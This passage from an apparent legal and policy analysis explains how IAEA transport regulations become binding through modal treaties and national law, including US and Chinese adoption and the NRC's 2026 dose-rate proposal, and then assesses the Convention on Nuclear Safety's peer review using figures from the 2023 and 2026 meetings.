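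A court applying this test to a nuclear accident would need a measure of appropriate care, and the IAEA standards would be an obvious choice. Experts from many countries prepared them, governments could comment on them, and a state that rejected one without an equivalent replacement would have trouble explaining why. *Pulp Mills* is a partial precedent, because the ICJ compared the technology of a mill in Uruguay with a European Commission reference document on best techniques in the paper industry, though that document bound neither Uruguay nor Argentina. In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the Court also accepted that non-binding norms can help to determine what diligence requires.

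But *Pulp Mills* also gives a reason not to take this too far. Argentina relied on impact assessment guidelines from the UN Environment Programme. The Court held that Argentina and Uruguay had to take these non-binding guidelines into account because a treaty between them expressly referred to guidelines from international technical bodies. A state with no comparable treaty clause could argue that it need not take the IAEA standards into account. That argument would be harder for a party to the Convention on Nuclear Safety to make if that treaty makes the standards relevant to its duties.

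Even where a court consulted the standards, "taking into account" is weaker than compliance. A state could show that it reached the same level of safety by other means, which the standards permit. The claimant would also have to connect the departure from the standards with the harm or a serious risk of it, so a missing document in a licence file would seldom be enough.

Courts have had few chances to settle the matter in nuclear disputes. In the *MOX Plant* case, Ireland challenged a British plant at Sellafield for making fuel from plutonium and uranium. In 2001, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea declined to stop the plant from opening but ordered the two governments to cooperate and exchange information. Ireland later withdrew its claim, and no tribunal ruled on whether Britain had taken enough care.

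The due diligence argument is therefore plausible but largely untested for nuclear safety. It would help Japan more than China in a case about the radiological safety of the Fukushima discharge, since Japan could cite years of IAEA reviews as evidence of care. Those reviews would help Japan much less on consultation and the choice between alternatives, because the Agency reached no conclusion on either issue.

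## How the transport regulations become binding law

The IAEA can impose its safety standards only on operations it assists, and courts have hardly tested the argument that the standards define the care a state must take. In transport, however, treaties on shipping, aviation, road and rail oblige their parties to apply rules that reproduce most of SSR-6, the IAEA's transport regulations, although SSR-6 itself remains non-binding. The limit on radiation beside a loaded vehicle is one example of a provision that gains legal force this way.

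### What SSR-6 regulates

SSR-6 covers every stage of a journey, from the design of the package to its receipt at the destination. It aims to keep the radioactive contents inside the package, limit the radiation outside it, prevent a nuclear chain reaction, and prevent damage from heat. Pope (1985), who helped to administer the regulations at the IAEA, described two principles behind them in *Towards greater regulatory harmony*. The regulations specify what a shipper has to achieve, but not how. They also place the burden of safety on the package as far as practicable, so that a driver or dock worker can handle it with the same care as any other dangerous cargo.

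How strong a package must be depends on how hazardous its contents are. A Type A package, typical for hospital supplies, must survive rough handling. A Type B package, used for spent fuel and other highly radioactive cargo, must survive a severe accident. Each radioactive substance has two limits, called A1 and A2, on how much a Type A package may hold. A1 applies to material that cannot easily disperse, such as a source in a sealed metal capsule, and A2 applies to everything else.

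SSR-6 also limits the dose rate around the vehicle. When one consignor has sole use of a lorry, known as exclusive use, the dose rate two metres from its sides may not exceed 0.1 millisieverts (mSv) per hour. At that rate, someone who stood there for ten hours would receive 1 mSv, the usual annual limit for a member of the public.

### The UN Model Regulations

The IAEA's Board of Governors approves this limit as part of SSR-6. The text then goes to the committee of government experts, under the UN Economic and Social Council, that maintains the UN Model Regulations. These regulations are a template for rules on all dangerous goods, from explosives to acids, with radioactive material as Class 7. They allow a shipper to use the same classifications, labels and documents on a lorry, a ship and an aircraft. The committee revises them every two years. They are recommendations, so the limit is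 not yet legally binding.

Fitting the IAEA text into the template takes some rewriting. In 1997 the American expert on the committee rearranged the IAEA's 1996 edition to fit it, and *Draft Amendments to the Model Regulation on the Transport of Dangerous Goods* (United Nations, 1997) marks the changes paragraph by paragraph. The draft left out transport by post, which has its own convention, and extended the IAEA's advice on emergency response to all dangerous goods. It also treated the IAEA's detailed rules on applications for package approval as advice to national authorities, and changed "shall" to "should" throughout them. The current Model Regulations use "shall" again in these provisions. Negotiators can alter the text each time it is transferred, but the two-metre limit has not changed.

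### Ships, aircraft, lorries and trains

The limit becomes binding when the bodies responsible for each means of transport copy it into their own dangerous-goods rules, known as modal rules. For ships, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) puts it into the International Maritime Dangerous Goods (IMDG) Code, which has been mandatory since 2004 under SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee amends the code every two years, and governments do not have to ratify each amendment. An amendment takes effect, and binds governments that did not respond, unless objections come from more than a third of the parties or from parties with at least half the world's merchant tonnage.

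For aircraft, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) publishes Technical Instructions, also every two years. A panel of experts drafts them and the ICAO Council approves them. Annex 18 to the Chicago Convention, the basic treaty on civil aviation, requires each state to take the measures necessary to achieve compliance with them. A state may depart from the instructions if it notifies ICAO of the difference. Some rules are stricter for aircraft. A package with more than 2 mSv per hour at its surface cannot fly without special approval, whereas a lorry under exclusive use may carry packages with up to 10 mSv per hour. For air shipments, the two-metre limit matters mainly during road transport to the airport.

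No worldwide body regulates the transport of dangerous goods by land. In Europe, the ADR agreement covers international carriage by road and the RID regulations cover rail. Both bind the states that have joined the underlying treaties, and experts from those states amend the rules every two years. European Union law extends the same rules to journeys within a member state. Some countries outside Europe, including Morocco and Nigeria, have joined ADR. Elsewhere, each government decides the rules for land transport, according to the IAEA's description of its *Regulations for the Safe Transport of Radioactive Material* (2018).

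In the last step, states put the regulations into national law. Pope found that they did this by copying the IAEA text into their statutes, referring to it, rewriting it in their own legal style, referring to the modal rules based on it, or combining these methods. Whichever method a government chooses, a haulier that exceeds 0.1 mSv per hour at two metres breaks national law and is accountable to national inspectors.

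The table follows the 2018 edition of SSR-6 through these steps.

| Text | Who decides | What makes it binding | When the 2018 edition reached it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SSR-6 | IAEA Board of Governors | Nothing, outside assisted operations | 2018 |
| UN Model Regulations | UN committee of experts | Nothing | 2019 |
| Technical Instructions (air) | ICAO Council | Chicago Convention, Annex 18 | January 2021 |
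| ADR and RID (road and rail) | Expert bodies of the parties | The ADR agreement and the rail convention | January 2021 |
| IMDG Code (sea) | IMO Maritime Safety Committee | SOLAS convention | Optional from January 2021, mandatory from June 2022 |
| US package rules | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | US federal law | Approved in April 2026 |

The international steps took two and a half to four years. The 2025 edition will probably take at least three, because the UN committee adopts its amendments in December of even-numbered years and the rules for each mode of transport follow about two years later. If the committee takes up the new edition in December 2026, air, road and rail rules based on it would apply from January 2029.

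### Why carriers and ports enforce the rules

Many states applied the transport rules before they had to, so the treaties do not fully explain why the rules are so widely used. Pope reported preliminary results from a survey of 42 IAEA member states in the mid-1980s. All used internationally developed rules in some form, and 62% used the maritime code, almost twenty years before SOLAS made it mandatory. The sample may have favoured states with well-organised regulators, but it included developing countries and most regions of the world.

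A more practical explanation is that packages cross borders. A port can turn away a container with the wrong documents, and an airline can refuse a package at the cargo desk. Either could otherwise face penalties, lose insurance cover or expose its staff to radiation. A refusal soon costs the shipper money, especially if the package contains medical substances that decay within days. A nuclear power station, by contrast, stays in one country, and no foreign official has to accept its design before it can operate.

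The approval system gives foreign authorities a more formal veto. Some packages, including many for fissile material (material that can sustain a chain reaction), need "multilateral approval", which means that the authorities in the country of origin and in every country the package travels through or into must approve the design or shipment. Approval is not needed from countries that an aircraft carrying the package flies over without a scheduled stop. A lenient certificate from one government is therefore of little use if another country on the route rejects it.

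American certificates are likewise valid only for journeys within the United States unless a foreign authority revalidates them against SSR-6, as NRC's *Modernizing Package Certification Requirements* (2026) explains. A manufacturer that wants to sell or use a package abroad therefore has a commercial reason to meet the IAEA text, even if its own government would accept less.

### What changed in the 2025 edition

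The IAEA revised the regulations by amending individual paragraphs and kept the existing numbering. According to the preface to the IAEA's *Regulations for the Safe Transport of Radioactive Material* (2025), it added seven paragraphs and deleted five, and left each deleted paragraph's number in place with a note. Keeping the numbering is convenient for governments whose laws cite SSR-6 by paragraph.

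The largest change is the recalculation of the A1 and A2 limits. The new list also has separate entries for uranium enriched up to 10% and up to 20%, levels required for some new reactor designs. WNTI reports a ten-year transition, which gives shippers time to replace packages and recalculate what each may hold, but also lets them keep using the old figures, including the lenient ones. If the ten years run from publication and the modal rules change only in 2029, about seven years of the transition would remain when the new limits become binding internationally.

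Some simple package designs never needed a regulator's approval. Packages of these designs that were made to the 1985 editions of the transport regulations may not be shipped after 31 December 2035.

Applicants for package approval must now also justify how the design takes ageing into account. The 2018 edition already required designers of every package to consider ageing, but it required this justification only for packages meant to be shipped after storage, as spent fuel often is. Designers of sealed capsules must now consider ageing too.

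The new edition relaxes some requirements. Certain packages must undergo tests that simulate rough handling, and the surface dose rate previously could not rise by more than 20% during these tests. A 20% increase is hard to measure if the package emits very little radiation, so the new edition allows an increase of up to 10 microsieverts per hour if the surface dose rate is below 50 microsieverts per hour, 20% of that threshold. It also exempts two more kinds of cargo from the special rules for fissile material: residual contamination on the surface of uranium hexafluoride cylinders, and packages that contain very little fissile material relative to their mass.

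### Adoption in the United States

Two agencies regulate the transport of radioactive material in the United States. The Department of Transportation (DOT) sets the rules for labels, vehicles and carriers, and is the official US authority in dealings with other countries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) certifies Type B packages and packages for fissile material under 10 CFR Part 71. Both agencies' rules contain the two-metre limit.

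The NRC began its latest alignment with the IAEA in November 2016, when it published an issues paper on possible changes. It held a public meeting, received 49 sets of comments, and in 2019 published a draft analysis comparing new regulations with guidance, individual exemptions and doing nothing. The NRC's formal proposal, *Harmonization of Transportation Safety Requirements With IAEA Standards* (2022), followed in September 2022. PHMSA, DOT's hazardous materials agency, issued a companion proposal, *Hazardous Materials* (2022), for the rules on carriers and shippers.

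NRC staff sent the commissioners a final text, which the agency released in September 2024 as *SECY-24-0069* (NRC, 2024). The commissioners approved it nineteen months later. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) recorded their vote on 13 April 2026. By then the 2018 edition was eight years old, and the IAEA had published its successor four months earlier.

The approved rule had apparently not taken effect more than four months after the vote. The NRC had not yet published it in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, when *North American Member News April 2026* (Supko, 2026) described it on 11 May. The rule is also missing from the NRC's *Effective Dates for Sections of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations in 2026*, last updated on 27 August. The NRC may have been waiting for DOT, since the two agencies try to keep their regulations consistent.

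Earlier US updates were slow too. The NRC amended its rules in January 2004 to reflect the IAEA's 1996 edition. DOT adopted the 2009 edition in July 2014, through PHMSA's *Hazardous Materials Compatibility With the Regulations of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2014), and the NRC followed in June 2015. The IAEA had already issued a newer edition in 2012, which the agencies left for the following round. According to a Federal Register notice, DOT and the NRC invited public comment on the next revision of SSR-6 in February 2022, seven months before they formally proposed to adopt the edition it would replace.

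The delay comes mostly from domestic procedure, and part of that procedure is useful. Commenters on the 2019 analysis warned that four years was too short to replace old packages. The NRC agreed and proposed eight years, because designing, approving and building a new package could take that long. A previous four-year limit had led to requests for extensions. But when the procedure takes longer than the IAEA takes to write a new edition, US rules are always behind the current one.

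### Deliberate American departures

The NRC planned to adopt only part of SSR-6, which exempts small amounts of fissile material from the special packaging rules if shippers stay within certain mass limits. The NRC's 2022 proposal included the exemption for packages with up to 3.5 grams, but left out the IAEA's cap on the total in a consignment. For another exemption, it set a higher mass limit than the IAEA's. It also kept several American exemptions that have no equivalent in SSR-6, and declined to add an exemption that depends on approval by a national authority.

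One commenter asked the NRC to match the IAEA limits exactly, to avoid confusion over exports. The NRC replied that its licensees would then lose the existing exemptions, and that the differences gave shippers flexibility. American exporters can still follow the stricter IAEA limits for shipments abroad, so the differences are unlikely to block trade.

The NRC decided differently on solar heating. Package designers have to show that the sun will not overheat the contents, and the IAEA's heating figures were about 3% higher than the American ones. Certificate holders objected to the cost of new calculations, but the NRC proposed the IAEA figures, partly because foreign authorities would then accept packages it had approved. A shipper can put less material into a package for export, but a package design cannot easily meet one heat standard at home and another abroad.

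### The proposal for a higher dose rate

The NRC went further in July 2026, when it proposed an exception to the two-metre limit itself that would raise the permitted dose rate from 0.1 to 0.5 mSv per hour for some shipments under exclusive use. The proposal is part of a wider revision of the agency's rules that President Trump ordered in May 2025. It is mainly for microreactors, small reactors that operators could move by lorry with the fuel inside. A reactor moved soon after shutdown would still be highly radioactive, and enough shielding to meet the present limit might make the package too heavy or too large to transport.

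The exception would apply only to packages with a very large radioactive content, which already require route controls and vehicle inspections. The licensee would have to warn the inspection authorities along the route and make sure they were prepared. The NRC relied on a study by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which found the highest public doses among people stuck in traffic beside the lorry and among vehicle inspectors. The study estimated a dose of 0.586 mSv for a single inspection at the new limit.

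The NRC calculated that an inspector could carry out about 85 such inspections a year before approaching the 50 mSv limit for radiation workers. However, an inspector who is not a radiation worker would exceed the public limit of 1 mSv on the second inspection. The NRC recognised this problem, and the required coordination is partly meant to ensure that inspectors are qualified or have other protection. Someone beside the lorry would reach the public limit after two hours instead of ten. A traffic jam that long is unusual but possible. The study covered only one type of microreactor, so NRC staff would have to check other designs individually.

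The direct savings look small. In the NRC's example, removing half an inch of steel would save about $25,000 per package, or $52.5 million over forty years if the industry builds about 2,100 microreactors. The stronger argument is that certain emergency shipments might otherwise be impossible.

SSR-6 has no equivalent exception, so foreign authorities could not revalidate these packages under it. The NRC acknowledges that use would be "effectively limited to domestic U.S. shipments". Even for those shipments, the shipper would need a special permit or an exception from DOT, whose own limits would not change. Morgan Lewis' *NRC proposes flexible safety demonstration for transportation package certification* (2026) notes that the existing certification route would remain available. The NRC accepted comments until 26 August 2026. Until it adopts a final rule, the limit of 0.1 mSv per hour continues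 to apply.

The same proposal would bring other American rules closer to the IAEA's by adopting an IAEA guide's figures for the forces that lifting and tie-down points must withstand. This would make it easier for American packages to gain approval abroad and for foreign packages to gain approval in the United States. The NRC seems to value harmonisation mainly where it helps packages cross borders, and is more willing to depart from SSR-6 for domestic cargo.

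### China's modified adoption

China has stayed closer to the IAEA text. Its mandatory national standard, GB 11806-2019, is a "modified adoption" of the 2012 edition of SSR-6, according to the translation in Code of China's *Safety Transportation Regulations for Radioactive Materials* (2019). The foreword describes the technical content as consistent with SSR-6 apart from a few deviations, which it lists. The drafters replaced references to international standards with Chinese ones, adapted the chapter on approvals to national practice, and removed the introduction and three annexes. They also rearranged much of the text and added a table that matches each Chinese clause with its IAEA counterpart.

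Most of these changes affect the form of the rules. The chapter on approvals is the most likely to differ in substance, because it determines which packages and shipments Chinese officials must examine. The NRC, by contrast, worked through SSR-6 issue by issue and openly chose different limits for some materials. An exporter can compare the Chinese standard with SSR-6 more easily than it can compare the NRC's rules, although the foreword is the ministry's own account and does not show how officials apply the standard.

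China was not much faster than the United States. Its environment ministry approved GB 11806-2019 in January 2019, seven years after the IAEA edition on which it is based. By then, the IAEA had already published its 2018 edition. The previous Chinese version dated from 2004. GB 11806-2019 also refers to the 17th revised edition of the UN Model Regulations, from 2011, and under its terms only that edition applies. Such fixed references make the law certain, but they do not incorporate later revisions.

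### Several editions in force at once

These delays mean that different editions apply at the same time. Pope warned in 1985 that many countries would have different rules for different means of transport unless the international bodies introduced changes together. An IAEA technical meeting had recommended a common starting date of 1 January 1988 for the 1985 edition. The modal rules now follow a shared two-year cycle. This has largely solved the problem internationally, but national rules often lag behind.

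On 10 February 2026, DOT's hazardous materials agency proposed to update its references to the international rules (Supko, 2026, *North American Member News February 2026*). The proposal covers the 2025–2026 Technical Instructions and the latest amendment to the IMDG Code (National Law Review). The Technical Instructions had already applied internationally for more than a year, and the maritime amendment had become mandatory in January 2026. A shipper that followed the current international rules could therefore have broken the older American ones.

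According to PolicyRisk (2026), a service that tracks regulation, the American authorities dealt with this by issuing a notice in December 2024 that they would take no action against shippers and carriers who followed the newer air or sea rules in the meantime. This keeps cargo moving, but shippers depend on the authorities choosing not to enforce the rules instead of on a clear legal right.

Packages also stay in use after the edition they were designed to meet has been replaced. An approved package carries an identification mark that may end in "-85" or "-96", which shows the edition it meets. The NRC's 2022 proposal would phase out approved designs that have neither suffix, all of which date from before April 1996, and keep the others. Two packages on the same lorry may therefore lawfully comply with different editions. Some overlap is unavoidable, because replacing every package whenever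 the IAEA revises its text would be expensive and would often improve safety little. Inspectors and port officials therefore need to know which older rules still apply.

### Refusals to carry compliant cargo

Carriers and ports can refuse packages that break the rules, which helps to enforce them, but they can also refuse packages that meet every requirement. The treaties set conditions for carrying radioactive material but do not oblige a shipping line or an airline to accept it. If such cargo is a tiny part of a company's business, the company may prefer to avoid the paperwork.

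The IAEA set up a working group on these refusals and delays, which published a White Paper in 2026. Hunt (2026), in *White Paper aims to facilitate safe and secure transport of radioactive materials*, reported that it was presented at the Agency's General Conference that September. The White Paper attributes the problem to fear and lack of knowledge about radiation, complicated and inconsistent regulations, insurance and other costs, and difficulties with carriers and logistics. Director General Grossi told the meeting that refusals occur even with companies in countries that favour transporting radioactive materials.

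A delayed shipment may postpone a patient's scan or cancer treatment. The White Paper also lists higher costs, and risks to safety and security when material is held up. More than 20 million packages of radioactive material need transport each year, but Hunt's report does not include the number that carriers refuse or delay. He quoted mainly speakers from the IAEA, supportive governments and the nuclear industry, all of which want the cargo to move. A carrier might have explained that some refusals are reasonable, such as when a ship will call at a port that does not accept radioactive material.

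Better harmonisation would remove some of the causes of refusals, particularly where a shipment passes through several countries with different editions in force. It would do little about fear or commercial reluctance, so the working group also relies on national focal points, official contacts who help to resolve individual cases. By August 2026, 75 were in place, in an organisation of about 180 states. The group was due to hold its final meeting in December 2026, with responsibility passing increasingly to the member states. Its members expect to reduce the effects of refusals substantially but not to eliminate them.

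## The Convention on Nuclear Safety and its peer review

A diplomatic conference in Vienna adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety on 17 June 1994. The convention sets general duties, and its parties normally meet every three years to question one another about how they fulfil them. No treaty makes the IAEA standards on the design and operation of nuclear power plants binding in the way that the transport treaties make SSR-6 binding.

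### Why the duties are general

The Chernobyl accident of 1986 led within months to two treaties, one on notifying other countries of an accident and one on helping them deal with it. A treaty on preventing accidents came only in the 1990s, when Western governments were worried about the Soviet-designed reactors still running in Eastern Europe. Governments, national regulators and the IAEA worked on the text in a series of expert meetings, according to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's page *Convention on Nuclear Safety*. Thirty-eight countries signed the treaty on 20 September 1994, the day it opened for signature.

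In the preamble to the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), the parties commit themselves to applying "fundamental safety principles" rather than "detailed safety standards". The preamble also recognises that international safety guidelines are updated from time to time and can therefore offer guidance on current ways of achieving a high level of safety.

One reason for the choice, given in that passage, is that technical standards change every few years, whereas amending a treaty requires a new round of ratifications. Detailed rules in the Convention would soon have been out of date. Another is sovereignty, since the preamble reaffirms that responsibility for nuclear safety rests with the state that has jurisdiction over the plant.

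The drafters also needed the countries with the most worrying reactors to join. The Convention could enter into force only after 22 ratifications, including 17 from states with at least one reactor that had started up. A government whose older plants fell short of current standards would have had little reason to ratify a treaty that immediately put it in breach. General duties kept such governments in the Convention but made a breach hard to prove.

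The preamble's reference to guidelines has limited legal effect. A preamble helps to interpret a treaty but does not normally create duties, and this one does not name the IAEA standards. It therefore gives a court less reason to consult the standards than the treaty clause in *Pulp Mills* would, and departing from them does not in itself breach the Convention.

Many of the Convention's duties come from a volume of Safety Fundamentals that the IAEA published in 1993, a predecessor of the current one. Some of the Agency's most general principles therefore became treaty law for nuclear power plants, while the requirements and guides beneath them remained optional.

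### What the parties must do

The duties apply to land-based civil nuclear power plants and to the storage and waste facilities on the same site that directly serve them. Research reactors, separate fuel factories, military reactors and floating power stations fall outside. A plant also leaves the Convention's scope once its operator has permanently removed all the fuel from the core and stored it safely, and the regulator has agreed to a decommissioning programme. Lithuania, which closed its last reactor in 2009, presented itself in 2026 for the first time as a country without nuclear installations, as reported in VATESI's *Lithuania's success in implementing the provisions of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). (VATESI is the Lithuanian regulator.)

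Within this scope, the Convention covers most of what a national regulator would cover. Parties must ensure that the licence holder has prime responsibility for safety, that each plant has enough money and trained staff throughout its life, and that radiation doses stay as low as reasonably achievable. They must also have emergency plans that have been tested, and consult neighbouring parties that a proposed plant is likely to affect. Five articles show how demanding these duties are and what their limits are.

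Article 6 requires a state to review, as soon as possible, the safety of plants that already existed when it joined. Where necessary, the state must urgently make "all reasonably practicable improvements". If a plant cannot be brought up to the necessary level, plans "should" be carried out to close it as soon as practically possible, and the timing may take account of energy supply and of social and economic effects. The article uses "shall" for review and improvement but the weaker "should" for closure, which is the most burdensome of these steps for a government.

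Under Article 7, each party must have national safety requirements, a licensing system that prohibits running a plant without a licence, inspections, and enforcement powers that include revoking a licence. The article does not specify what the national requirements must contain. A country starting a nuclear programme must therefore look elsewhere for their content, and the IAEA standards are an obvious source.

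Article 8 requires each contracting party to have a regulator with adequate authority, competence, money and staff. Each party must also take appropriate steps to keep the regulator's functions effectively separate from those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. The article does not prescribe an organisational structure, so parties can disagree about whether a regulator under an energy ministry is separate enough.

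Article 14 requires comprehensive safety assessments before construction and throughout a plant's life, updated to reflect operating experience and significant new information. Like the similar IAEA requirement, the article sets no interval, so a party that does not follow the ten-year cycle in the IAEA guide does not automatically breach the Convention.

Article 18, on design and construction, requires plants to have several reliable layers of protection against a release of radioactive material, an approach known as defence in depth. Their technology must be proven by experience or qualified by testing or analysis, and their design must allow people to operate them reliably. The article sets no numerical limit on the probability or size of a release and does not require old plants to be brought up to the standard of new ones. Switzerland tried to amend the article after the Fukushima accident.

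Most of these articles require a party to "take the appropriate steps" to ensure a result, so two governments can take quite different steps and both claim to comply.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Convention on Nuclear Safety is an "incentive Convention", in the words of its preamble. It relies on reports and on review by other parties instead of inspection or sanctions. According to the Canadian regulator's page, it is "not designed for controls and sanctions" and is based on the parties' common interest in higher levels of safety.

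The Convention does not authorise inspectors to enter plants, and it gives no body the power to fine a party, suspend its rights or order it to close a reactor. The IAEA has strong powers over projects it assists, but under the Convention it serves only as the secretariat, organising the meetings and circulating the documents.

If parties disagree about what the Convention means or how it applies, Article 29 requires them to consult at a meeting of the parties. It does not provide for arbitration or give any court jurisdiction. The Convention is the main treaty on nuclear power plants, but its provisions for settling disputes are weaker than those in the IAEA's standard assistance contract.

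The Convention's firmest obligations are procedural. Each party must submit a report before every Review Meeting and attend the meeting, where it is entitled to a reasonable opportunity to discuss the other parties' reports.

### One review cycle

The cycle that ended in April 2026 began with an organisational meeting on 5 September 2024. There the parties formed seven Country Groups, each including countries with large nuclear programmes, countries with small ones and countries with no plants. They also elected a chair, a rapporteur and other officers for each group. Under the IAEA's *Guidelines regarding the Review Process under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2023), no officer may serve in the group that reviews their own country.

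The parties revised these guidelines before the reports were due. Under the 2025 revision, published by the IAEA, a draw assigns the parties to groups and is restarted if it puts three of the seven largest nuclear programmes in the same group. A country with no nuclear plants and no declared plans for any may choose to submit a minimum report that covers only its emergency plans for an accident at a nearby foreign plant.

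National reports were due on 1 September 2025. Each report is a self-assessment, normally prepared by the regulator with help from ministries and plant operators. It explains article by article how the country meets the Convention, and describes what the country has done about earlier findings. The other parties had until 15 December to post written questions on a restricted website. A coordinator for each group sorted the questions and looked for common themes. Answers were due on 16 March 2026.

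The peer review takes considerable work. A team at ASNR, the French regulator, drafted questions and comments for more than 80 countries, according to ASNR's *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). France received more than 240 questions, compared with an average of about 56 across all parties. ASNR shared the work of answering them with the French plant operators.

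During the first week of the Review Meeting, the seven groups met at the same time. Each country gave a short presentation, answered questions and discussed its report with its group. Only group members could take part fully, but other parties could join the discussion if they had sent substantive questions about that country, and the rest could watch. Olivier Dubois of ASNR chaired a group of fourteen that included Ukraine, Canada and Romania, which run nuclear power plants, and Iceland and Ghana, which do not.

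The group then agreed on a Country Review Report by consensus. The rapporteur had drafted it before the meeting. It may contain four kinds of finding:

- a Challenge is a difficult issue for the country, which may be a demanding project or a weakness that it needs to correct;
- a Suggestion is an action needed to improve how the country carries out its obligations;
- an Area of Good Performance is a significant achievement, even if other countries have done the same;
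- a Good Practice is a new or revised measure that contributes significantly to safety, has worked in at least one country, and is not yet in wide use.

In the second week, the rapporteurs presented the results to all the parties, who negotiated a Summary Report and adopted it by consensus. Each country must address its Challenges and Suggestions in its next national report, which begins the next review cycle.

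### What stays confidential

Article 27 makes the content of the debates confidential. The Country Review Reports, national presentations and rapporteurs' reports go onto the restricted website, which is open to every party but not to the public. Journalists may attend the opening session and the part of the final session at which the parties adopt the Summary Report. In 2023 the parties rejected video links to the group sessions, partly because of the risk to confidentiality, according to that year's *Summary Report*.

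The Summary Report is public. Under the guidelines, it lists which parties submitted and presented reports but does not link any safety concern to a named country. A reader can learn, for example, that Mali sent no report, but not which country has trouble keeping qualified inspectors.

National reports have become more open. All parties made theirs public for the first time after the 2017 meeting, according to World Nuclear News' *Greater transparency for nuclear safety convention*. Under the current guidelines, the IAEA publishes each report within 90 days of the meeting unless the country objects. Governments may also release their own review documents, as Canada and Switzerland have done. Ramzi Jammal, the Canadian official who presided over the 2017 meeting, wanted other leading regulators to do the same. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's May 2017 slides, *Convention on Nuclear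 Safety*, called on them to publish their Country Review Reports and their questions and answers.

### The Tenth Review Meeting in numbers

The Tenth Review Meeting took place in Vienna from 13 to 24 April 2026. By then the Convention had 98 parties (97 states and Euratom), 37 of which had nuclear power plants that were running, under construction or permanently shut. The table compares the 2026 *Summary Report* with the 2023 report. The 2023 meeting combined two review cycles because of the pandemic, and its figures for reports and questions are for the later cycle.

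| | 2023 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parties | 91 | 98 |
| Attended | 81 | 87 |
| Submitted no national report | 8 | 13 |
| Submitted a report late | 9 | 11 |
| Asked no written questions | 30 | 33 |
| Written questions | 5,112 | 5,481 |
| Questions never answered | 72 | 79 |
| Good Practices | 15 | 22 |
| Areas of Good Performance | 241 | 207 |
| Challenges | 201 | 164 |
| Suggestions | 61 | 57 |

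Attendance held steady at 89%, and about a third of parties again asked no questions. The share that submitted no report rose from 9% to 13%, or thirteen parties. Five of these had also submitted nothing in 2023 and another five had been late, so the problem is largely that the same countries are falling further behind. New members contributed little to the rise, since only one of the seven countries that had joined since 2023, Liberia, failed to report.

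None of the thirteen operates a nuclear power plant. Of the 33 countries that asked no questions, only Mexico has operating power reactors, and of the eleven that reported late, only China does. Participation is close to complete when measured by reactors instead of by countries.

The 79 unanswered questions may matter more for safety. Only Bangladesh, Lebanon and Tunisia failed to respond to questions. Lebanon and Tunisia had submitted no report for others to ask about, so most of the unanswered questions were probably for Bangladesh. Bangladesh was building its first nuclear power plant, so regulators elsewhere would have particular reason to want its answers.

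The findings are harder to compare over time. The 2017 meeting produced 228 Challenges, 55 Suggestions and four Good Practices. The number of Challenges had fallen by more than a quarter by 2026, but this does not show that plants have become safer, because the groups decide case by case what counts as a Challenge. The 2023 meeting discussed how inconsistent these decisions were. The parties then introduced checklists for positive findings, but in 2026 they still noted that methods and results differed among the groups. Good Practices can be compared only from 2017 onward, when the parties began to apply the definition strictly.

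The number of Suggestions is more revealing, because a Suggestion comes much closer than a Challenge to a finding that a government is not carrying out the Convention well enough. A Challenge can simply be a large project, such as reviewing several licence applications at once, which was one of two key issues that ASNR reported for France. Seventy-nine parties presented reports in 2026, and the groups issued fewer than one Suggestion per party on average.

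### Does the review change what states do?

Canada's record is easier to follow than most because its regulator publishes the national reports, the country's answers to questions and some of the Country Review Reports. In 2014, Canada's group issued it a Challenge to invite an IAEA mission to examine its emergency preparedness. Canada had to address the Challenge in its next national report, in August 2016, and hosted the mission in June 2019.

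Canada met the Challenge, although it took five years. This does less to show that the review was the cause, because Canada was already revising its emergency arrangements after Fukushima. According to the guidelines, countries under review have often already identified their Challenges themselves, so the group may have recorded something Canadian officials were already considering. The Challenge also called only for an invitation, not for any particular improvement in emergency planning. A Challenge that a government had resisted and later accepted would be stronger evidence, but outsiders can rarely look for one while most Country Review Reports remain restricted.

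Critics of the Convention see self-reporting as its main weakness. Each government chooses what to report, and the reviewers cannot visit plants to check. The UK government, for example, concluded in its ninth national report that its approach was "meeting the requirements" of the Convention. In the executive summary of its *Canadian National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2022), the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission presents the report as demonstrating that Canada continued to meet its obligations. Both claims may well be true, but a regulator with serious problems could make the same claims.

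The procedure also encourages politeness. The country under review is part of the group that must reach consensus on the findings, so it can resist wording it dislikes. The guidelines list tact among the desirable qualities of a rapporteur. The 2023 version called for the Country Review Report to comment on the national report's quality and transparency. The 2025 revision drops both topics from the recommended contents, although other parties may still comment in writing on whether a national report is detailed enough.

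Uneven participation adds to these problems, because a party that asks no questions isn't reviewing the others. Under the guidelines, each party should read and consider every national report, of which there were 85 in 2026. A regulator with a handful of staff can hardly do that. Diplomatic pressure seems to help. The *2017 NSSG Report* (2017), from the G7's nuclear safety group, credited the Canadian presidency and coordinated approaches by G7 governments for the number of national reports that year. The IAEA put the number of reporting countries at 79. The 2026 meeting took a milder approach, encouraging full participation and asking the secretariat to continue its training.

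The confidentiality that critics dislike is also the first argument for the system, because regulators lead the delegations and an official may admit a weakness to foreign colleagues more readily if newspapers will not report it. The 2026 Summary Report describes the discussions as a "lively and frank exchange of views", but this is weak evidence because the parties wrote the description themselves and used almost the same phrase in the 2023 report. The written questions are better evidence of scrutiny. There were nearly 5,500, and 99% were answered, although parties at the 2023 meeting complained that some answers had lacked technical substance.

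The review also has some force because it is repeated. A government that ignores a Challenge has to explain itself three years later, often to a different set of countries. Reviewers know the IAEA standards, as the guidelines expect of rapporteurs, so a state that departs from a standard may have to explain why, even though the Convention does not require it to comply.

A regulator can also use a finding to argue for investment at home. In 2026 Switzerland received one Challenge, on the long-term availability of technical expertise. In ENSI's *CNS Review Meeting 2026* (2026), the head of the Swiss regulator cited it as evidence that the country needed to keep investing in expertise. A finance ministry may find such a request harder to refuse when foreign experts have endorsed it. This could be the review's most practical effect, but it depends on the regulator wanting the criticism. The effect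 would be much weaker where the regulator is the problem or the government does not listen to the regulator.

The peer review probably helps competent regulators carry out their existing plans somewhat better. There is little public evidence that it has made a reluctant government change its approach.

### The Zaporizhzhia plant

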